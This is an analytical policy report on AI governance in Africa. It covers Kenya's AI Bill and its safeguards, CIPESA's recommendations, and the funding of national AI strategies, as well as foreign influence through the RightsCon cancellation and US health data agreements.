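- **Workers.** Kenyans who label data, moderate content and rate AI answers help train foreign models. CIPESA wants them to have rights over the data that employers collect about their performance.
- **The state.** People should be able to challenge a public body's AI decision just as they can challenge a company's.

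Some of these requests probably go beyond what guidance can do. A regulator can use a guidance note to interpret the Data Protection Act, but generally can't use one to add duties or prohibitions. The complete ban CIPESA wants on real-time remote biometric identification in public, for instance, would be much safer in a statute.

### How would the safeguards work?

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill contains the most detailed procedures in the three countries. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which would create an AI Commissioner, who would sort systems into four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. The table combines the bill's main procedures with details from CIPESA's comments on the Kenyan guidance.

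| Safeguard | Who acts, and when | What the public can see | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI, before launch | CIPESA's addition: a summary of each data protection assessment, without trade secrets | The Commissioner, who also reviews public-sector assessments; courts can impose up to KSh 5 million or two years in prison, or both |
| Transparency | Suppliers and users disclose; the Commissioner keeps a register | The system's purpose, how automated it is, steps against bias, and a list of high-risk systems | The Commissioner; courts can impose up to KSh 1 million or six months, or both |
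| Human oversight | A qualified person, when a decision may affect rights or safety | The system's degree of automation, as above | The Commissioner; CIPESA adds that the reviewer must have real power to change the result |
| Redress | The affected person complains after a decision | The Commissioner's annual report to Parliament | The Commissioner can investigate, inspect systems and impose fines |

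As a hypothetical example, suppose Uganda had all these procedures and its revenue authority planned an AI system to flag taxpayers for possible fraud. CIPESA's 2025 study lists Uganda among governments that use AI for purposes including fraud detection, but the only use at the revenue authority in CIPESA's submission is customs risk profiling, which helps officials decide what to inspect.

The authority and its supplier would carry out the assessments before launch. In the data protection assessment, they would check, for example, whether the authority may lawfully combine tax returns with mobile money records. The human rights impact assessment would be broader, covering whether the system flags market traders more often than salaried workers and what happens to a trader's business during an investigation. The authority would need to talk to traders, who could explain that one person's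 account often holds a whole savings group's money.

The assessment should also estimate what share of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose 1% of a million taxpayers commit fraud, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest taxpayers. It would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent. At that error rate, a flag could justify reviewing someone's tax return but not freezing their bank account.

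Next, the commissioner would review the assessment and add the system to the public register. CIPESA wants the methods behind Kenya's automated tax processes made public, but publishing the exact rules for detecting fraud could help fraudsters avoid being caught. The authority could instead publish the types of data it uses and its error rates, and show the rules to an independent auditor.

Once the system was running, a flagged trader would learn that software had picked out her return. Ugandan law already gives people a right to be notified of some automated decisions. She could ask an official with the power to cancel the flag to review it, and then complain to the commissioner. The Kenyan bill's penalties are fines and prison terms, which would punish a careless official but not repay a trader for weeks of lost business. The redress that CIPESA wants in Uganda should therefore include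 compensation.

### Have any of the 14 countries passed an AI law?

In Kenya, Senator Karen Nyamu's AI bill came out in February 2026, shortly after the High Court issued an order on a petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI, iAfrica reported. The bill had its first reading on 2 April. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament, still listed it at the second-reading stage in August, with no recorded vote.

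Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had recommended the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The bill is stalled but not formally defeated, because a committee's recommendation is not a vote of the full Senate.

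Nigeria's position is less clear. In January the government was moving towards a comprehensive legal framework for AI, according to Quick News Africa's *NiDO-Worldwide hails FG’s move to establish comprehensive AI legal framework* (2026). In June Godwin Agaba Ochube wrote in an opinion article, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), that the country still had no binding AI-specific statute. In July THISDAY published *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It is unclear whether that act has since become law or how much of it concerns AI.

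CIPESA's finding that none of the 14 countries had an AI law still holds for Kenya, and held for Nigeria at least until June. For the other 12, it is safest to assume the finding is accurate only as of September 2025. Egypt was already planning an AI law then, and CIPESA reported that parliamentary committees in Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia had begun to debate AI legislation. Zimbabwe's new strategy is not a law, so it does not affect the finding.

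### Is it too early for an AI law?

Kenya's Senate committee thought the bill's penalties were too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi largely agrees about the burden, since most Kenyan AI firms are small start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, worries that a student with a small project would have to follow rules meant for billion-dollar companies.

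These worries have some basis in the bill. Its high-risk category includes AI in agriculture, education and healthcare, so a student who released a crop-disease app without an assessment could, in principle, go to prison. CIPESA partly addresses this by asking Kenya's data regulator for simplified registration and assessment templates, which would reduce the paperwork but would not help a developer who did not know the law applied.

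There is also a case for looser rules while the technology is changing. In *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) says other countries are converging on flexible principles. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, calls Kenya's earlier preference for soft law (unenforceable strategies and guidelines) "arguably appropriate" in *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*. Kimumwe, by contrast, argues that because AI is evolving, countries need laws that define it clearly and suit local conditions.

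Ochube gives a more concrete reason to legislate. He argues that Nigeria's data protection act governs how data is handled but largely does not cover biased or discriminatory decisions by AI systems. In the fraud example, a revenue authority could collect every record lawfully and still wrongly accuse thousands of people.

Weak regulators are a harder problem for CIPESA, because it found in its own research that existing data protection authorities lack money and technical staff. Kenya's AI Commissioner would have had to classify systems, audit them, investigate complaints, supervise trials of new products and run nationwide literacy programmes. A new office would compete with the data regulator for the same few experts. Kimumwe proposes guaranteeing oversight bodies a clear mandate, enough resources and independence from politicians. These are the right conditions, but a legislature that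 can't meet them should probably start with a smaller law.

The bill only partly met Kimumwe's condition. Parliament would have had to approve the Commissioner's appointment. But the President could have dismissed the Commissioner for reasons including incompetence, on the recommendation of a cabinet secretary, a political appointee.

Governments could also use an AI law against their critics. Kenya's bill would make it an offence to distribute AI-generated content that uses someone's likeness without explicit consent and is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy". The maximum sentence would be two years. This would cover a malicious deepfake, but a prosecutor could also use it against a cartoonist who mocks the president. CIPESA recommends in general terms that AI laws follow national constitutions and international human rights standards. An explicit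 exemption for satire and journalism would be better.

A narrower law on how public bodies use AI would avoid many of these objections. It would cover tax, policing and welfare systems, leave out most start-ups that don't sell to the state, and contain no speech offences. It would address CIPESA's concern about security agencies that escape oversight, but it would not cover the digital lenders that CIPESA worries about in Uganda. Monyango, CIPESA's Kenya researcher for the 2025 study, argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must stay accountable when AI influences hiring, lending and insurance. Private lenders would need separate rules, perhaps through existing financial regulators.

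### Have governments paid for their strategies and carried them out?

Kimumwe doubts it, and says most African countries with a strategy or policy, finished or in progress, give no budget for it. Kenya is an exception, and its estimate averages about KSh 30 billion a year. But its 2026/27 budget gave the entire ICT sector KSh 8.6 billion, less than a third of that amount, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online.

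Kimumwe also worries about divided responsibilities. In Rwanda, a Responsible AI office in the ICT ministry is in charge of implementation, the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines, and the cybersecurity authority oversees data protection. Ethiopia divides the work between a national AI institute, a ministry and several sector regulators. He accepts that sharing the work can add legitimacy, but he expects conflicts over priorities and power.

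*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) broadly supports him. It found that most strategies lack indicators or reporting systems to track progress, that governments rarely turn ethical language into binding rules, and that few regulators have the technical capacity to audit algorithms. Shehu and Onunwa work for Column Content, a private company with no evident link to CIPESA, so their findings give his view some independent support. However, they reviewed policies and did not audit public accounts.

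According to the summary in Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, the review covered 20 countries and found that only a handful, such as Egypt and Ethiopia, had moved from planning to tangible results. It also ranked Kenya first for funding. This can be consistent with Kimumwe's account of the Kenyan budget, because a country can lead a poorly funded group and still fall far short of its own plan.

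Egypt and Ethiopia are awkward success stories for CIPESA because their freedom scores are very low. To measure progress on CIPESA's demands, researchers would need to count completed impact assessments, systems listed on public registers and complaints that led to a remedy.

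## How do outside powers shape African AI policy, and what say does Africa have in global rules?

African governments buy much of their digital infrastructure with foreign money. Nanfuka argues in her 2026 essay *Is Africa's Digital Future Being Bargained Away?* that this gives foreign powers influence over policy. The essay is about digital policy in general and does not mention AI, but it matters for AI policy because AI systems need the data, networks and data centres that these deals cover.

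### Nanfuka's argument

Nanfuka starts with RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights that was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, in May 2026. The Zambian government "postponed" it at the last minute. The organiser, Access Now, blamed foreign interference and said Zambian officials had reported pressure from Chinese diplomats over Taiwanese participants.

Nanfuka notes that Chinese firms such as Huawei have invested heavily in African fibre-optic networks and "smart city" systems, and that China has put more than USD 110 million into Uganda's national data network. She concedes that not every African decision involving China is coerced, but argues that dependence "can narrow the room for resistance when political demands are made".

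Nanfuka sees problems with powers other than China. The United States, for example, has signed health agreements with many African governments that tie funding to data sharing. She accepts that African governments must work with foreign powers and companies, but asks whether they have the laws and institutions to do so without giving up civic space, control of data or democratic accountability.

She proposes that governments submit major data-sharing and infrastructure agreements to parliamentary review and public discussion. They should publish contracts for critical digital systems, including the terms on data storage, access, transfers and the supplier's liability. Organisations that co-host global conferences in Africa should demand enforceable guarantees of non-discrimination and free assembly.

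### Did China get RightsCon cancelled?

Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives the organiser's account. On 27 April, a day after a government press release endorsed the conference, Zambia's technology ministry telephoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressing the government because Taiwanese civil society groups planned to attend. The following evening, state media announced the postponement of the event, which Access Now had expected to draw more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. Several informal sources then told Access Now that the event could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded groups at risk, including the Taiwanese, even from online sessions, but Access Now refused.

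Thabo Kawana, permanent secretary at Zambia's information ministry, admitted that "diplomatic sensitivities" had played a part but called claims of external pressure "mischaracterisations" (Heard, 2026, *Zambia’s ‘diplomatic sensitivities’, digital rights and superpower in Africa*). A local organiser cited in Human Rights Watch's *Zambia Summit on Human Rights, Technology Effectively Canceled* (2026) also described Chinese displeasure about the Taiwanese guests. Human Rights Watch could not independently verify a Chinese role, and the Chinese embassy in Lusaka did not immediately respond to its questions.

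Some observers doubt that China was to blame. Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka* quotes Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, who wrote that human rights groups had blamed China without providing evidence. The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa told Heard that China was an "excuse". Next door to the conference centre, Parliament was considering at least 70 bills, several of them repressive, and a general election was due in August.

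Sishuwa is probably right that the government had its own reasons to cancel. But a government using China as an excuse would normally blame it in public, and Zambia has publicly denied outside pressure. The reported demand to exclude Taiwanese participants also makes more sense as a response to Beijing than as a way to protect domestic bills from criticism. The main weakness in the case against China is that most of the public evidence comes from what unnamed Zambian officials told the organisers.

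Li (2026) combines the explanations in *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, describing how Chinese pressure, domestic politics and shrinking online freedoms intersected before the election. This is compatible with Nanfuka's statement that outside pressure can "contribute" to narrowing civic space and is most dangerous where local institutions are already vulnerable. However, she mentions neither the election nor the government's denial, so readers get little sense of how disputed China's role is.

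China's economic weight in Zambia is easier to establish. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision*, which Nanfuka appears to have used as a source, says that Zambia owes China USD 5.7 billion and sold it more than USD 5.6 billion of goods in 2025. China also helped pay for the conference centre. Just Security mentions a USD 30 million grant, and Human Rights Watch gives a reported cost of USD 60 million.

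### What do the US health agreements require?

The US agreements are part of the America First Global Health Strategy, which the US government launched in September 2025. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counted 36 signatories worldwide as of 19 November 2026. Nanfuka writes that the agreements involve sharing "comprehensive national health data for periods of up to 25 years".

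That figure probably comes from mixing up two kinds of agreement. According to Zawya's *Trump's health funding model as Kenya deal frozen*, the data-sharing agreements last seven years. The 25 years came from earlier drafts of an agreement on specimens (biological samples and genetic data from pathogens that could cause epidemics). Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From Prescriptive US Health Deals* reported that a leaked Zambian draft similarly set ten years for data and 25 for pathogens. Kenya's government says it did not sign a specimen agreement, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

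Other reports are closer to Nanfuka's version. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* describes the 25-year provision as covering sensitive health data as well as pathogens. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article for China's state news agency, says Washington asked Ghana for 25 years of its citizens' health records. For Kenya, seven years is the better-supported figure, because the country's health minister confirmed a data agreement of that length.

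It is also better supported for Uganda. Lerner and Barry-Jester report in *Digital Colonialism* (2026) that the United States will get direct access to nine Ugandan health data systems for seven years, under a deal that provides USD 1.7 billion in aid over five years. The US government says the data will be aggregated and anonymised. The US envoy to Kenya, Carla Benini, has likewise said that patient data under the Kenyan agreement is anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026).

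The Ugandan terms give some reason for doubt, because one of the nine systems manages individuals' electronic medical records. A donor that only wanted totals, such as the number of people taking HIV drugs, could ask Uganda to calculate them. Anonymising records would not address Nanfuka's other complaint either, that African countries hand over data without guaranteed access to the vaccines or research that may come from it.

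Some of the data also has a political use. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined agreements with seven African countries. All the agreements give the US government broad access to information to check compliance with the Helms Amendment, which bars the use of US foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning.

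Nanfuka's account of Kenya was out of date when it appeared. She says that a court had suspended the country's health agreement with the US, and the High Court did block the health data transfers in December 2025. But Kamau reported on 9 June, in *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect* (2026), that the Court of Appeal had lifted the block. CIPESA published Nanfuka's essay on 16 June, according to a reprint, CIPESA's *Civic Space in Africa Is Not Only Constrained By Arrests, Vague Laws* (2026). A further appeal ruling followed in October, so the earlier appeal decision may have been temporary.

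### Does dependence stop governments from refusing?

The October ruling came after Nanfuka's essay, but it is some of the best evidence for her main claim. According to Capital FM's *CoA Clears Kenya-US Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), the judges let the agreement go ahead because patients relied on it for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, and some could die without it. The government had said the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans.

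The judges decided that interrupting treatment was the greater danger while the legal dispute continued, and left open whether the data sharing was lawful. That is a reasonable decision about patients, but it lets Kenya send data abroad before any court has ruled on whether it should. If the challengers win, a judge in Nairobi will find it very hard to get the data back.

Still, Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, reports that Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia rejected the US terms, mainly because of the demands for health data. Zimbabwe had done so by February and Ghana in April, so Nanfuka understated their position in June when she said that they had "expressed reservations". The head of Ghana's data protection commission, Arnold Kavaarpuo, objected that ten US entities could have accessed data without Ghana's prior approval.

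Zambia also resisted for months after Washington tied the health money to a deal on critical minerals. In September 2026, Cullinan described it as still struggling to secure the aid on terms it could accept.

Dependence makes it harder, but not impossible, for a government to refuse a foreign power. Its response also depends on what that power asks for. Anja Kovacs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, speculated to Heard that losing a conference attended mostly by foreigners was easier for Zambia than losing funding it needed. Minerals and health records are worth far more to Zambia than a conference, which could explain why its government may have yielded to Beijing within days but bargained with Washington for months.

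African governments sometimes buy foreign technology without outside pressure. Nanfuka says that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend at least USD 1 billion a year on surveillance technology from American, British, Chinese, European and Israeli companies. These governments can choose among many suppliers, so they are buying the technology because they want it.

### Would her remedies work?

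Nanfuka's most useful proposal seems to be publishing contracts. Critics of the US health agreements have had to rely partly on leaked drafts, and the confusion over the 25-year figure shows how hard it is to debate terms few people have seen. A published contract would at least let a patients' group or a data regulator check how long the agreement lasts and who can use the data.

How much parliamentary review can achieve depends on the parliament. It could matter a good deal in Kenya, where Okiya Omtatah, the senator challenging the health agreement, has objected partly over Parliament's role in approving such deals. In Zambia, the ruling party dominated the parliament that was considering the repressive bills. A vote there would have made the government explain itself in public but would probably not have stopped it.

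Guarantees for conferences have a similar limit. Access Now had a signed memorandum of understanding with Zambia's technology ministry and an official invitation for participants who needed visas, but neither saved the event. An enforceable guarantee would need a penalty, such as a duty to repay participants' costs, and even then a government might pay rather than upset its largest official creditor.

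Zambia will soon have another chance to try some of this. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that Zambia and China have opened talks on AI infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications. Conditions are easy to set at the start of negotiations, but if Zambia publishes the eventual contracts, its citizens will be able to check whether those conditions were included.

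### Borrowed laws, borrowed money, borrowed models

Some critics describe foreign influence over African technology as a kind of colonialism, a label that makes quite different problems sound alike. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, argues that another form of colonial rule still dominates Africa, although most of the continent is independent of the traditional kind. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the US health agreement "digital colonialism".

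Kimumwe worries about the copying of foreign laws without much consultation. Kenya's AI bill looks like an example, since its four risk levels closely resemble those of the European Union's AI Act. But one of the bill's worst problems for small developers comes from a departure from the EU law. Kenya's drafters included agriculture in their list of high-risk uses, while the EU's list has no heading for it, so the bill would burden a student with a crop-disease app more than a closer copy would have.

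Foreign money and advice are harder to replace. The University of Oxford's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* argues that African AI strategies and training programmes promise autonomy but often depend on capital, expertise and infrastructure that outsiders control. CIPESA has made a related point about public consultations that rely on donors, though its own work on Lesotho's data policy also had German support. Donor money can influence which subjects get workshops and which are put off, but it does not make the resulting policy bad.

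African countries also import AI systems trained mostly on foreign data, which is why CIPESA asked for local datasets in Uganda. Even if a country writes its own AI law and pays for its own regulator, an imported model might still serve its people badly. To fix that, developers need local data, people who speak the local languages, and money for testing.

A country can store its data at home and still depend on the foreign company that built the data centre. Georgetown University's *Huawei Helping or Hindering African Countries Secure Their Data Sovereignty* quotes Cheikh Bakhoum, director of the state agency Sénégal Numérique, as saying that a Huawei-built centre would let Senegal "better control its destiny". Senegalese courts can more easily protect government data once it is moved home, but Huawei keeps some leverage if Senegal needs it to repair and upgrade the equipment.

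Buying from more suppliers would help. *Africa's digital edge* (2026), from the European Union's security research institute, EUISS, says African governments are already trying to do this as China, the United States, South Korea and India compete for their markets. It presents the trend as an opening for closer cooperation with Europe, another outside power with its own interests.

African governments have good reasons to borrow some rules. A small ministry cannot test every rule itself, and companies that operate across borders find similar laws easier to follow. Kenya's Data Protection Act draws heavily on the EU's data protection regulation, including the requirement for an impact assessment, which Worldcoin failed to carry out. Kenyans got a useful judgment in the Worldcoin case under this largely imported rule.

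CIPESA also draws on foreign models. Its policy brief on Uganda used foreign best practice, and its staff judge Zimbabwean and Kenyan policy partly by UNESCO's Recommendation. This is consistent with Kimumwe's criticism if the objection is to copying without consultation, but not if it is to foreign models in general. CIPESA would do well to distinguish between the two objections.

### Africa's say in global rules

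Separate deals with a powerful country can weaken Africa's position in global negotiations. Critics quoted by Zawya say the long specimen-sharing terms in deals with the United States undermine World Health Organization talks on how countries should share pathogens. A government that has already promised its samples to Washington has less to offer in exchange for vaccines.

Many African governments take no part in AI diplomacy. Lillian Nalwoga, one of the editors of CIPESA's 2025 study, reported that two African heads of state took part in the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and that 11 African countries endorsed its declaration. Those 11 countries are a fifth of the African Union's members.

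The two numbers probably have different causes. Travel costs and busy schedules can keep a president away from New Delhi, but a government can endorse a declaration from home. Endorsement requires an official with time to read the text and a minister willing to approve it, and a ministry with few AI specialists could easily never get to it. Some governments may also have seen little point in signing a non-binding document. Lack of interest in AI is a less convincing explanation, given the turnout at the Kigali summit a year earlier.

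Endorsements are a poor measure of influence, because a government can sign a text it had no part in writing, or change a paragraph and then decline to sign. To find out how much say Africa had, researchers would need to compare the drafts to see which African proposals reached the final version.

African states have more weight at the United Nations, where they hold 54 of the 193 seats in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, and it scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents American and Chinese laboratories from filling the panel. Members serve as individuals, so African scientists on the panel do not represent their governments.

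Neither body can make binding rules. The Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. African delegates could therefore get a paragraph on computing power or local languages included without any country agreeing to pay for either.

Groups like CIPESA have no vote at the UN, so they have to rely on persuasion. CIPESA supported a joint statement from the Global South in July 2026, the month set for the Geneva meeting. Such statements are easy to produce and let small organisations speak together, but delegations can ignore them. They would probably do more good if the groups also took them to ministries in their own countries before officials settled their negotiating positions.
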